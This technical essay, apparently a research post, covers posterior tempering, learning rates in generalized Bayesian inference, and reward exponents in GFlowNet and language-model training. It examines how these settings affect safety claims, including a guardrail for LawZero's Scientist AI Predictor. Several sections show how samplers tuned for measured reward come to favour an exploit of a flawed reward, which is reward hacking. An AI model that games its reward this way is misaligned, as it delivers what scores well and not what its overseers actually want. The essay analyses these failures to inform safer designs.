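| Mean of θ | 0.667 | 0.682 |
| Standard deviation | 0.131 | 0.097 |
| Probability that the coin favors tails | 11.3% | 3.9% |

An analyst can make this mistake without tempering anything. If a faulty script records every toss twice and the analyst treats the 20 records as independent, Bayes' rule gives Beta(15, 7). The formal temperature is one, but relative to the 10 real tosses the inverse temperature is two. An analyst who knows about the duplication can correct for it by setting w = 0.5 on the 20 records.

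Weaker dependence can have a larger effect. Suppose every pair among n normally distributed measurements has correlation r, and the analyst treats the measurements as independent. With a flat prior, the analyst gets the correct posterior tempered with w = 1 + (n − 1)r. A correlation of 0.1 gives w = 1.9 for 10 measurements and 10.9 for 100, so the error grows with more data. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif warn that combining sources without checking for overlap can make beliefs too concentrated.

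The privilege of temperature one is therefore conditional. It guarantees that the posterior follows from the model, including whatever the model assumes about independence.

### When the model is wrong

A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the true distribution. Under suitable conditions, the posterior still concentrates around the best available hypothesis, but it can be far too narrow. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) illustrates this with a normal model that assumes standard deviation σ when the true value is σ*. The best exponent w on the likelihood is then (σ/σ*)². If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time at w = 1, and setting w = 1/4 raises this to 95%.

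Misspecification can also stop the posterior from settling on the best hypothesis. If the model contains only 30% and 70% coins but the real coin is fair, an even mixture of the two hypotheses matches the real coin's probabilities, although neither does alone. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed that in richer models the posterior can keep its weight on poor hypotheses that happen to predict well in combination. A small enough w prevents this. The exact condition is that the average of (p(x|θ)/p(x|θ†))^w over the true data distribution must be at most one for every θ, where θ† is the best hypothesis. In the normal example, this holds when w is no larger than (σ/σ*)².

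Nobody can check that condition without knowing the truth, so Grünwald and van Ommen proposed an algorithm called SafeBayes. For each candidate w between 0 and 1, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, and records the average log loss of hypotheses drawn from that posterior on the next observation. It then picks the w with the lowest total loss. Because it scores hypotheses individually, a w does not score well just because a mixture of poor hypotheses predicts well.

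In neural networks, the helpful correction can go the other way. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that image and text classifiers predicted better at temperatures below one than at one, which became known as the cold posterior effect. They applied the power to the prior as well as the likelihood. Laurence Aitchison suggested that carefully curated labels are part of the reason. Suppose two people label each image independently and the dataset keeps only the images on which they agree. If each person chooses a label with probability p, both choose it with probability p², so w = 2 gives the correct likelihood. For an image that each person would call a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, the two agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and disagree with probability 0.42.

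Zhang, Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that misspecification produces the cold posterior effect only when the temperature-one posterior underfits, meaning it fits even the training data less well than it could. They also showed that a cold posterior can be an ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood. On these accounts, the effect is evidence against the particular models researchers used, not evidence that a correct model needs a temperature other than one.

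### When a loss replaces the likelihood

Sometimes an analyst wants to learn one quantity, such as the median income in a city, without modelling the whole distribution. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, propose replacing the negative log-likelihood with a loss. For a median, the loss of a candidate value θ on an observed income x is the distance |θ − x|. The update, known as generalized Bayes, is

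posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × total loss).

This is an exponential sampler with the prior as base distribution, negative loss as reward and w as inverse temperature. Bissiri and colleagues prove that the penalty for moving away from the prior must be the KL divergence if the result is to be the same whatever the order of the data.

Units then matter again, because the strength of the update at w = 1 depends on whether the analyst writes incomes in dollars or thousands of dollars. Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can be multiplied by an arbitrary factor and devote a section of their paper to choosing w.

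Researchers disagree about whether the result still represents beliefs. Bissiri and colleagues call it a valid update of beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi call it a "decision posterior", a randomized rule for choosing θ, unless the loss passes their test. Since expected utility alone gives no reason to randomize, they attribute the spread of a decision posterior to a preference for staying near the baseline. The distinction matters for temperature because a belief of 70% can be checked against how often such beliefs turn out true, but if the 70% depends on an arbitrary w, it has no such meaning until someone calibrates w.

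We can't learn w from the data by picking the value that makes the total weight largest, because that value is w = 0, which ignores the data altogether. For the particular sequence of ten tosses above, the total is 1 at w = 0, 1/1,320 at w = 1 and 1/813,960 at w = 2. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif prove a similar result for possibility functions, which give the best hypothesis a rating of one instead of requiring the ratings to total one.

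### Methods for setting the weight

Bissiri and colleagues suggest treating the prior as worth about one observation. The analyst chooses w so that w times the expected loss from one observation equals the expected loss from the prior. The prior's expected loss is the average drop in log prior density from its peak. With a normal prior and squared-error loss, the prior's expected loss is 1/2 and the expected squared error is the variance σ², so w = 1/(2σ²), which is the weight in a normal likelihood. A flat prior has no peak and so gives w = 0, and Bissiri and colleagues advise against using the method in that case.

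Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker instead choose w by matching information. They measure the information in an update as the squared change in the slope of the log density, averaged over the prior. Multiplying the log-likelihood by w multiplies this quantity by w². They set w so that the expected information from the real data equals what an ordinary update would produce if the model were true. When the real data are more variable than the model predicts, w falls below one.

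Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin aim to choose w so that 95% credible regions contain the true value about 95% of the time. Their algorithm draws many new datasets from the original one with replacement and computes a 95% credible region for each. If fewer than 95% of the regions contain the original estimate, w is too high and the algorithm lowers it. This requires fitting the model many times for each candidate w. Simon Lyddon and colleagues avoid the repeated fitting with a formula for w that matches the posterior's spread in large samples to the spread obtained by randomly reweighting the data.

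Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with the last three methods. In one experiment, they fitted a linear regression with four coefficients to 1,000 simulated datasets. The model assumed that the size of the errors was constant, but it actually depended on one of the predictors. In the mildest version, with 100 observations, coverage of nominal 95% regions ranged from 89% to 95%. The table gives the average w and the coverage in the most severe version.

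| Method | w, 100 observations | Coverage | w, 400 observations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

On the same data, the methods give values of w that differ by more than a factor of four, some above one and some below. Syring and Martin's method performs best, but the comparison measures coverage, which that method is designed to target, and Martin helped to develop it. Wu and Martin also note that there is no formal proof that it works.

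No choice of w can fix a posterior centered in the wrong place. In a second experiment, Wu and Martin estimated the smallest improvement in a medical measurement that patients notice, using a logistic model with the wrong shape. In the most severe version, coverage for all four methods fell from above 70% with 100 observations to between 23% and 29% with 400, because more data narrowed the intervals around a wrong value. When they replaced the likelihood with a loss that counts misclassified patients, Syring and Martin's method gave w = 0.23 and 96% coverage with 400 observations, while SafeBayes gave w = 0.97 and 62% coverage. A loss can thus target the right quantity when the likelihood does not, but the result then depends heavily on how the analyst sets w.

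*Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) describes the choice of the learning rate w as a subject of ongoing research, and *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) proposes inferring w.

### A safety argument that needs the posterior

The clearest case in AI safety where the temperature matters is the Scientist AI Predictor from LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organization. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes it as a neural network that estimates the probability of statements in natural language. Its training data distinguish established facts from claims that someone made. The training objective must be zero at the Bayesian posterior given those data and positive everywhere else, so the ideal end point of training leaves no temperature to choose.

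A guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates to decide whether to release an answer. It calculates how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that harm. If the increase is at least a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. A separate limit applies to the total increase in risk over a deployment, and Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if it exceeds this limit even with the guardrail in place.

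Tempering the target would change what α means. Suppose two causal models of the world, one safe and one dangerous, are equally plausible at first, and the data then favor the safe one by 100 to 1. If the system releases an answer, the probability of harm is 50% under the dangerous model and 0.1% under the safe one. If it withholds the answer, the probability is 0.1% under either model.

| Target | Probability of dangerous model | Probability of harm if released | Rise in log-odds |
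|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 9.1% | 4.6% | 3.88 |
| w = 1 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.79 |
| w = 2 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.05 |

With α = 1, the guardrail withholds the answer at w = 1 and releases it at w = 2. If the data had favored the dangerous model, w = 2 would have made the guardrail stricter instead. A low w isn't reliably cautious, because it moves the estimates toward the prior, which may underestimate the danger.

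The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of the training objective before training, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and random errors are very unlikely to be coordinated. In their example, if 10,000 independent errors each have a probability of 1%, the probability that all of them occur is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

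A tempered target would undermine that argument, because a single wrong exponent produces coordinated errors. At w = 2, the Predictor would underestimate risk on every query like the one above, even at zero training loss. More training would bring it closer to these errors instead of removing them. The theorem's algebra would still hold, but there would be much less reason to expect dangerous Predictors to be rare near the optimum.

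Like order-independence, the paper's requirement that training be "consequence-invariant" doesn't determine the temperature. It means that training must not favor a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has a matching symmetry. Any reshuffling of possible futures that preserves the past and the prior leaves the posterior unchanged. A tempered posterior has the same symmetry at every w, since it only reweights causal models by how well they fit past data.

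Even with the right target, the guarantees are relative to the posterior, as Bengio and colleagues state, and they assume that the posterior itself would keep the deployment within the risk limit. If a thousand web pages repeat one reassuring claim and the Predictor treats them as independent, its estimates will be too cold in the same way as the analyst's Beta(15, 7). The design can in principle avoid this, because the class of causal models includes ones in which the pages copied one another, and the data record the source and date of each claim. But the Predictor only approximates the posterior, so it would have to learn who copied whom well enough to give the repeated claim its proper weight.

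## How the exponent is chosen in practice and what it changes

When the target is an ordinary reward, researchers in practice try several exponents on a task and keep the one that gives the best results, since there is no equivalent of the sum over possible data to determine the exponent.

### Exponents in molecule design

Bengio and colleagues introduced GFlowNets as a way to sample in proportion to reward, but in their molecule experiments they trained the network on (R/8)¹⁰, where R is the rescaled docking score. A molecule that scores 8 therefore comes up 1,024 times as often as one that scores 4, rather than twice as often. Dividing by 8 keeps the numbers manageable, since 8¹⁰ is about a billion, and doesn't change this ratio because it scales every reward by the same factor.

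A formula in *GFlowNet Foundations* helps to explain the appeal of a high exponent. Bengio and colleagues show there that a sampler that picks options in proportion to R has an expected reward of

ΣR² / ΣR,

where the sums run over all options. Sampling in proportion to R² gives ΣR³/ΣR² instead. This is never lower, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that (ΣR²)² is at most ΣR × ΣR³. For rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the expected reward rises from 2.33 to 2.57. The same holds for any increase in the exponent: the rate at which expected reward rises is the covariance between R and log R, which can't be negative because the two go up together.

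This guarantee covers only the measured reward. The table applies exponents from published experiments to the earlier example of a million plans, in which 999,000 ordinary plans have reward 1, 999 good plans have reward 2, and one exploit has reward 10.

| Reward exponent | Probability of the exploit | Expected measured reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1.002 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 8.8% | 1.8 |
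| 6 | 48% | 5.4 |
| 8 | 98.8% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 10.0 |

Someone who tuned the exponent for average reward would choose 10 and get the exploit almost every time. Real rewards are distributed differently, so these percentages don't apply to molecules, but they show how much can change between one commonly used exponent and the next.

A lower exponent gives more variety, but variety isn't a sufficient goal either. In the original molecule experiments, a random agent's molecules had an average pairwise similarity of 0.23, against 0.44 for the GFlowNet's best thousand, but the random agent's molecules had very poor rewards.

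In *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024) used an exponent of 3 for short DNA strings that bind to a human protein, 5 for small molecules with a large gap between two electron energy levels, 6 for molecules that bind to the protein sEH (the target in the original experiments), and 8 for RNA strings. They took these settings from earlier work and multiplied them by a further factor, β. For the sEH task, β ranged from 1 to 5, so the reward was raised to powers between 6 and 30.

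### What later tuning found

More recent work still sets the exponent task by task. *Scalable and Cost-Efficient de Novo Template-Based Molecular Generation* (2025) uses an exponent of 8 for sEH with one molecule generator, 32 or 64 with a second, and a random value between 16 and 64 with a third. For two other proteins, it uses 48 with the first generator. These exponents are directly comparable only if the generators define the reward in the same way, so an exponent copied from another paper means little without the reward function it was used with.

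A higher exponent does not always give better results, even by the measures used to choose it. *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026) compared exponents on three RNA-binding tasks. An exponent of 1 did much worse than the others, and 20 gave the highest average reward. On one task, though, training at 20 was unstable and 10 did best overall. *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which a high exponent speeds up training but can make the network settle on good molecules it found early and miss others.

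*Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* tested much larger exponents, from 512 to 8,192, on three biological sequence tasks to see whether a large enough exponent could compensate for the large number of mediocre objects. Raising the exponent above 256 worsened results on two tasks and noticeably improved them on the third, which involved a fluorescent protein. No exponent performed as well as the paper's own alternative method. At 8,192, the training loss on the protein task reached the millions, but the network still performed decently.

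Apart from training stability, another reason to prefer a low exponent is that it amplifies errors in the reward model less. If the model overestimates one option's reward by 10%, an exponent of 10 makes that option 2.6 times as likely as it should be relative to the others, and an exponent of 48 makes it 97 times as likely. *Planning with Language and Generative Models* (2026) favors a small β for the same reason in an exponential sampler that designs wireless networks, but a β near zero leaves too little signal to guide the design. In its experiments, values between 0.5 and 1.5 worked best.

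All of these sweeps hold the reward function fixed and vary the exponent. They show that results are sensitive to the strength of selection, which for an exponential sampler is the same as sensitivity to the unit of reward. They can't show that the best exponent would suit a different reward. Most of them also measure success with the same reward that the sampler was trained on, so an exponent that favored exploits of that reward would score well.

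### One network for many temperatures

*Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (Zhang, Rainone and colleagues, 2023) provides a better test because it measured results on something other than the training reward. The task was to divide a computer program's operations among four processors so that the program finishes quickly. Running every candidate schedule on real hardware is slow, so training used a simplified model that ignores the time needed to move data between processors. The reward was based on speedup, meaning how many times faster the program runs than on one processor.

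They first tried sampling in proportion to speedup, but finding a fast schedule then took a prohibitive number of samples. They switched to exponential sampling with temperature σ:

log R = (speedup − 4) / σ.

Subtracting 4, the number of processors, does not change the sampling probabilities, but the temperature changes them greatly. At σ = 0.005, the value used for sampling, a schedule with a speedup of 3.2 is about 485 million (e²⁰) times as likely as one with a speedup of 3.1.

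Training at such a low temperature works badly. With σ fixed at 0.01, the network found slower schedules than with σ fixed at 0.03, even though the lower temperature favors fast schedules more strongly. So the researchers trained one network for a range of temperatures. For each update, they drew a random σ between 0.01 and 1, gave it to the network as an extra input, and computed the rewards at that temperature. A user can then choose the temperature when sampling. Sampled at 0.01, this network beat both fixed-temperature networks, and it could also be sampled at 0.005, below its training range.

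Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 schedules from the GFlowNet, kept the 100 that were fastest under the simplified model, and tested those under three more realistic models. The table gives the speedups for one real program. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm from the molecule experiments, and the genetic algorithm had previously done well on scheduling.

| Method | Simplified model | Inaccurate running times | Limited bandwidth | Slow connections |
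|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 3.22 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| PPO | 3.28 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| GFlowNet | 3.21 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.11 |

The GFlowNet was slightly worse than PPO on the measure used for training and clearly better when moving data took time. Its schedules were also the most varied, which made it more likely that some would avoid the simplified model's errors. This is good evidence that variety can protect against errors in a reward. But the final choice among the 100 schedules relied on the realistic models, so the result supports sampling followed by a trustworthy check rather than acting on a single random draw.

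Kim and colleagues found a simpler way to build such a network. To choose its next step, a GFlowNet computes a score for each possible step and turns the scores into probabilities. Their design, Logit-GFN, divides all the scores by a number that a small second network computes from β. A higher β gives a smaller divisor, which puts more of the probability on the highest-scoring steps.

The test of its accuracy used a three-dimensional grid with 32 positions along each side and high rewards near the eight corners. The entries below are the average gap between a cell's intended and actual probabilities, in units of 0.00001.

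| Training method | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate GFlowNet for each β | 3.69 | 2.48 | 5.36 | 5.37 | 5.36 |
| One Logit-GFN, trained on β from 1 to 3 | 3.61 | 2.38 | 1.49 | 1.28 | 1.96 |

An error of 5.36 is about what a sampler would have if it reached only one of the eight corners. From β = 3 upward, the separately trained networks therefore appear to have collapsed onto a small part of the target, although the target covers all eight corners equally. Low variety in a trained sampler can come from failed training as well as from a cold target, and we can't tell which from the exponent alone.

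On the small-molecule and DNA tasks, Logit-GFN also found more distinct high-reward objects than GFlowNets trained at any of the fixed exponents tried. Choosing a single exponent therefore matters less for discovery, though someone still has to choose the range of exponents.

The unit of reward cancels in the target distribution, but it still caused trouble in these experiments. Kim and colleagues scaled rewards up to 100 on the small-molecule task and to 10 on the others. The larger scale made the computation numerically unstable at β = 5,000, so they omitted that setting for small molecules.

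### Zero and negative rewards

GFlowNet training needs strictly positive rewards, because the loss uses their logarithms. Researchers usually deal with zero and negative rewards by raising low rewards to a minimum or by adding a small constant to every reward, and either choice sets the zero point of the reward scale.

The original molecule experiments replaced any score below 0.01 with 0.01. The size of this minimum matters because the search space was very large, with up to 10¹⁶ complete and partial molecules. Suppose 10¹⁶ useless molecules all sit at the minimum and one good molecule scores 8. With an exponent of 10, a minimum of 0.01 gives the useless molecules together less than a trillionth of the good molecule's weight. A minimum of 1 gives them about 9 million times its weight, so the sampler would almost never produce the good molecule.

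The same paper contains an experiment that directly changes the zero point of the reward, though Bengio and colleagues present it as a change in difficulty. They trained GFlowNets on a four-dimensional grid of 4,096 cells with 16 peaks, and added a constant of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 to the reward of every cell. The peaks have a total reward of about 40. A constant of 0.1 adds about 410 across the grid and a constant of 0.001 adds about 4, so the share of samples that land on a peak differs greatly among the three targets. The GFlowNet learned each target well, and Bengio and colleagues call it robust to the constant. This robustness applies to how well the network fits a given target, not to the target itself, which depends strongly on the constant.

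In Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFlow*, the constant matters for a language-model agent. SkillFlow trains a supervising model that solves tasks by calling on a library of skills and a second model that carries out its instructions. The paper describes the training as sampling sequences of actions "proportional to reward", but its formula is

probability ∝ (R + ε)^β,

where R measures how well the task was completed and ε is a small positive constant that lets even complete failures keep some probability.

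If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a successful sequence is ((1 + ε)/ε)^β times as likely to be sampled as a failed one. Lowering the constant ε therefore has the same effect as raising the exponent β. The ratio is 101 at β = 1 and ε = 0.01, and 121 at β = 2 and ε = 0.1. Knowing the exponent alone isn't enough to predict how often the sampler succeeds. If one sequence in a thousand is successful and β = 1, the sampler succeeds 9% of the time with ε = 0.01 and 91% of the time with ε = 0.0001.

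Some methods use only the order in which the original reward ranks samples, so its scale does not affect them. For example, *Order-Preserving GFlowNets* (2023) learns a new reward between a chosen minimum and 1.

### When the ideal language model has little variety

A developer who trains a language model with a KL penalty is also choosing a temperature, because the penalty sets the β of the ideal exponential sampler. This kind of training is closely connected to GFlowNets. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) sets out equivalences between GFlowNet training objectives and those of reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus.

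GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings cause the loss of variety that researchers often blame on imperfect training. With a weak KL penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, the ideal distribution itself tends to have a single peak.

The reason is visible in the odds between two answers x and y:

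log odds = log(μ(x)/μ(y)) + β(R(x) − R(y)).

Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct solutions, each with a reward of 1, and the original model produces the first 1,000 times as often as the second. Training makes wrong answers rarer, but the odds between the two correct solutions stay at 1,000 to 1 at every temperature β because their rewards are equal.

A higher reward can make up for a solution's rarity, but when β is large, both solutions keep a meaningful share only within a narrow range of reward differences. The two are equally likely when the rarer one's reward is higher by log(1,000)/β, which is 0.69 at β = 10 and 0.0069 at β = 1,000. At β = 1,000, raising this extra reward from 0.0023 to 0.0115 takes the rarer solution's share of the two from 1% to 99%. A tiny difference in how a grader scores two good solutions can therefore determine which one is sampled almost every time.

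The direction of the KL penalty matters less than many researchers assumed, because reversing it changes the formula for the ideal distribution but doesn't by itself bring back variety. GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards. They choose a threshold for a good answer and give each answer above it a bonus that cancels its disadvantage under the original model. In the example, the rarer solution would get exactly the extra log(1,000)/β. They report better quality and more variety for both language models and models that generate molecules. The bonus depends on β, so it works as intended only if β is known and the reward scale stays fixed.

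This account goes further than *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, where a KL penalty works against collapse. The penalty preserves the original model's proportions among equally good answers, which is the problem if those proportions are already lopsided.

### FlowRL's coefficient and its length correction

FlowRL applies GFlowNet training to language models to keep several ways of solving a problem. Zhu and colleagues rescaled rewards within each group of answers and tested several values of the reward coefficient β, of which 15 worked best. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was about 10 percentage points higher than that of GRPO, a widely used method that scores each answer against others to the same problem, and about 5 points higher than PPO's. A language model also rated FlowRL's solutions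 as more varied.

The correction for answer length makes the target much harder to interpret. The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, the word fragments from which models build text, so its logarithm can be in the thousands and can destabilize training. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the log-probabilities by the number of tokens. Leaving aside the weights on individual samples, the loss is zero when

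(1/length) × log(π(y)/μ(y)) = β × rescaled reward − log Z,

where π(y) is the new model's probability of answer y, μ(y) is the original model's, and log Z is a learned constant for each problem. The reward term is not divided by length. Multiplying both sides by the length shows that the effective inverse temperature is β times the length.

For two answers of 1,000 tokens whose rewards differ by one standard deviation, the ideal log-odds would thus shift by 15,000 instead of 15. Training stops far short of this, so the formula doesn't describe the finished model's behavior. But it does mean that FlowRL's variety can't be explained by a target that only weakly favors higher rewards. Other differences from GRPO and PPO, including the form of the loss and how far training proceeds, may matter more. The published comparisons change the whole training method, so they don't isolate the effect of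 proportional sampling.

Dividing the entire mismatch by the length would avoid this side effect, because a mismatch of zero stays zero. SkillFlow divides the mismatch by the number of steps in a sequence, although it also averages log-probabilities over the tokens within each step.

### Calibrating against a trusted measure

The designer can instead choose the coefficients using a second measure that they trust more than the reward, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* does for its sampler. The trusted measure can be slow or expensive because the designer needs it only to choose a few numbers, not to score every option.

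In the million-plan example, suppose careful human review gives ordinary plans a value of 1, good plans 2 and the exploit 0. The designer could try exponential sampling at several values of β and compare the average values.

| β | Average measured reward | Average value under review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.001 | 1.0010 |
| 0.6 | 1.004 | 1.0016 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.015 |

The measured reward keeps rising with β, while the value under review peaks near β = 0.6 and then collapses. Calibration also corrects for the unit of reward, but only if the designer repeats it when the scale changes. If someone doubles all the rewards and recalibrates, the best β halves and the sampler stays the same. Keeping the old β would change the sampler.

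The example also shows that calibration can achieve little when the reward is badly wrong. The best sampler is barely better than the base distribution, because raising β further favors the exploit more than it favors good plans. Finding the best β would also require reviewing many plans. At β = 1 the exploit appears in 0.8% of draws, so a designer who reviews 100 plans has a 45% chance of never seeing it and would then have no reason to lower β.

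## Which safety claims survive a change of reward scale

A β calibrated against human review suits only the reward function used in the calibration, but safety arguments for sampling are usually made about samplers in general, without specifying a unit or a zero for the reward. We can test such a claim by replacing every reward R with aR + b, where a is positive, keeping β and the base distribution fixed, and checking whether the claim is still true. The new rewards express the same preferences, so a claim that fails this test depended on an arbitrary choice of unit or zero.

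For exponential sampling only a matters. For proportional sampling only b matters, and b can't push any reward below zero.

| Claim | Exponential sampling, new unit | Proportional sampling, new zero |
|---|---|---|
| The sampler is much milder than a maximizer | Fails | Can fail if nearly all options share the lowest reward |
| Nearly equal rewards give nearly the base odds | Fails | Holds near the top of the range, can fail near the bottom |
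| A rare set of bad options stays rare | Fails | Can fail if the average reward is close to the lowest |
| The policy tolerates reward errors of a fixed size | Fails | Outside the theorem |
| Options that the base excludes stay excluded | Survives | Survives |
| Exact ties keep their base odds | Survives | Survives unless the tied reward becomes zero |
| A higher reward never lowers an option's odds relative to the base | Survives | Survives |
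| The sampler makes the best trade of reward against KL divergence | Survives | True only of log reward |

Claims of the form "for a low enough β, the sampler is safe" still hold when the reward scale changes, because a lower β can undo any change of unit. They don't help much in judging a particular system, whose β is already set.

### The reward-matching analogy

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues write that reward maximization can settle on any one locally optimal policy, while reward matching seeks "all the ways in which the reward can be high". They compare this to the difference between maximum-likelihood training, which can put all the probability on a single theory that fits the data, and a Bayesian posterior, which covers every plausible theory.

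The paper's main safety case doesn't need the analogy. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and an action has a 90% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. An ordinarily trained network may adopt either theory, so it may report no risk. If the theories are also equally simple, the posterior gives each half the weight and puts the risk at 45%, which a guardrail can act on. Each weight is proportional to a prior, which falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description, times a likelihood, so there is no reward to rescale. The paper introduces GFlowNets as a way to train networks to sample from such a posterior. The 2026 Predictor argument also relies only on a posterior.

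The analogy is weaker as a claim about rewards. Suppose the best two plans have rewards of 10 and 9, the worst plan has 0, and the base distribution is uniform. At β = 1, exponential sampling picks the best plan 2.7 times as often as the second-best. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises this ratio to about 22,000. The chance of seeing the second-best plan at least once in a thousand draws is then at most about 4%, although its reward is still 90% of the maximum.

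Literal proportional sampling does much better here. The odds are 10 to 9 in any unit. The worst plan already has zero reward, so the zero can't be raised, and adding a constant to every reward only brings the odds closer to even. More generally, if two options lie 90% and 100% of the way from the lowest reward to the highest, no permitted choice of zero makes their odds more extreme than 10 to 9. Proportional sampling therefore keeps covering the options near the top, though most of its draws may be mediocre ones. But Bengio and colleagues pair reward matching with maximum-entropy regularization, which normally produces an exponential sampler, and for an exponential sampler the claim depends on the unit.

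### Mildness and coverage

An exponential sampler with finite rewards never becomes a strict maximizer at any reward scale, because every option with nonzero base probability keeps some chance of being picked. But it can still pick the top option 99.9999% of the time. In the million-plan example, doubling the rewards raised the exploit's share from 0.8% to 98.5%.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the consequences in a small example with a specified true reward and a flawed proxy that overrates some rare, low-quality outputs. As β rises from zero, the average true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at β = 20. Holding β fixed and multiplying the proxy rewards by larger and larger numbers produces the same curve, so a designer who had tuned the system to the peak could move it off the peak by changing the unit of reward. With another proxy,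 whose largest error favors an output that was already common, the true reward falls from the start, and no choice of unit makes sampling on that proxy better than the base.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which such a curve has at most one turning point. Its theorem covers samplers whose odds shift toward higher-scoring options whenever the designer strengthens selection. Changing the unit of reward moves a system along the curve but doesn't change the number of turning points, which is a property of the whole curve.

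Coverage fails for a related reason, since a reward lead of δ multiplies the base odds by exp(βδ). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses this formula to explain reward hacking. If two images are equally common and the proxy reward is higher for the worse one, the ideal sampler produces the worse one more often. Changing the unit so that all rewards are multiplied by a raises the factor exp(βδ) to the power a, so a factor of 1.1 becomes about 13,800 when a is 100. The odds stay within a factor of ten of the base odds only if βδ is below 2.3. Judging whether two rewards are "nearly equal" in this sense therefore requires knowing both β and the unit.

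### A bound on bad options

Another hope is that harmful options will stay rare if they are rare in the base distribution. Let B be a set of bad options with total base probability μ(B). Exponential sampling multiplies each option's base probability by at most exp(β × highest reward), and the sum over all options is at least exp(β × lowest reward). Therefore

probability of B ≤ μ(B) × exp(β × range),

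where the range is the highest reward minus the lowest.

Suppose B has a base probability of one in a million, the reward range is 5 and β = 1. The bound is then 0.015%. If the rewards double, it rises to 2.2%. If they triple, it reaches 327%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%. The actual probability can also become high. If the bad options all have the highest reward and everything else has the lowest, tripling the rewards makes the sampler pick a bad option 77% of the time.

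The bound becomes useless once β × range reaches log(1/μ(B)), which is 13.8 when μ(B) is one in a million. Making the bad options ten times rarer raises this limit by only 2.3. If β stays fixed, changing the unit of reward can multiply β × range by any positive number.

Replacing the lowest reward with the average reward under the base distribution gives a tighter bound, which holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. This bound is very close to the exploit's true probability in the million-plan example, but it depends on the unit of reward in the same way.

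For proportional sampling, the corresponding bound on the probability of sampling from B is μ(B) times the highest reward divided by the average reward. This bound doesn't depend on the unit of reward, and it is loosest when the zero point is set at the lowest reward. With that zero point, if the average reward is a tenth of the highest, a set with μ(B) of one in a million is sampled with probability at most one in 100,000. If the average is only a millionth of the highest, the bound for the same set is 1 and rules nothing out.

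### How much reward error an entropy bonus tolerates

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that a policy trained with an entropy bonus also does well when an adversary alters the reward within certain limits. They fix the coefficient on the bonus, which is the temperature, at 1. For a single choice, the protected set contains every altered reward r̃ that satisfies

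log Σ exp(r(x) − r̃(x)) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the options. For any reward in this set, the policy's expected reward is at least its original expected reward plus its entropy minus ε.

In one example, two options have rewards 2 and 1. With ε = 2, the adversary can lower either reward by up to 1.85 if it leaves the other alone. If these rewards are in dollars and someone converts them to cents but keeps the entropy coefficient at 1, the theorem still holds, but the adversary's limit is now 1.85 cents. The policy also loses nearly all its randomness, as its entropy falls from 0.58 nats with rewards 2 and 1 to practically zero with rewards 200 and 100. The claim that the policy is robust to reward errors is therefore true at any scale, but the size of the errors it can tolerate depends on the scale.

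The result for changes in the environment has a different weakness, because adding a constant to the original reward changes the policy, as it does in proportional sampling. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the result applies when the designer trains the policy on the logarithm of a positive reward, plus a term for the environment's own randomness. Multiplying the original reward by a factor a only adds a constant to the logarithm, which doesn't change the policy.

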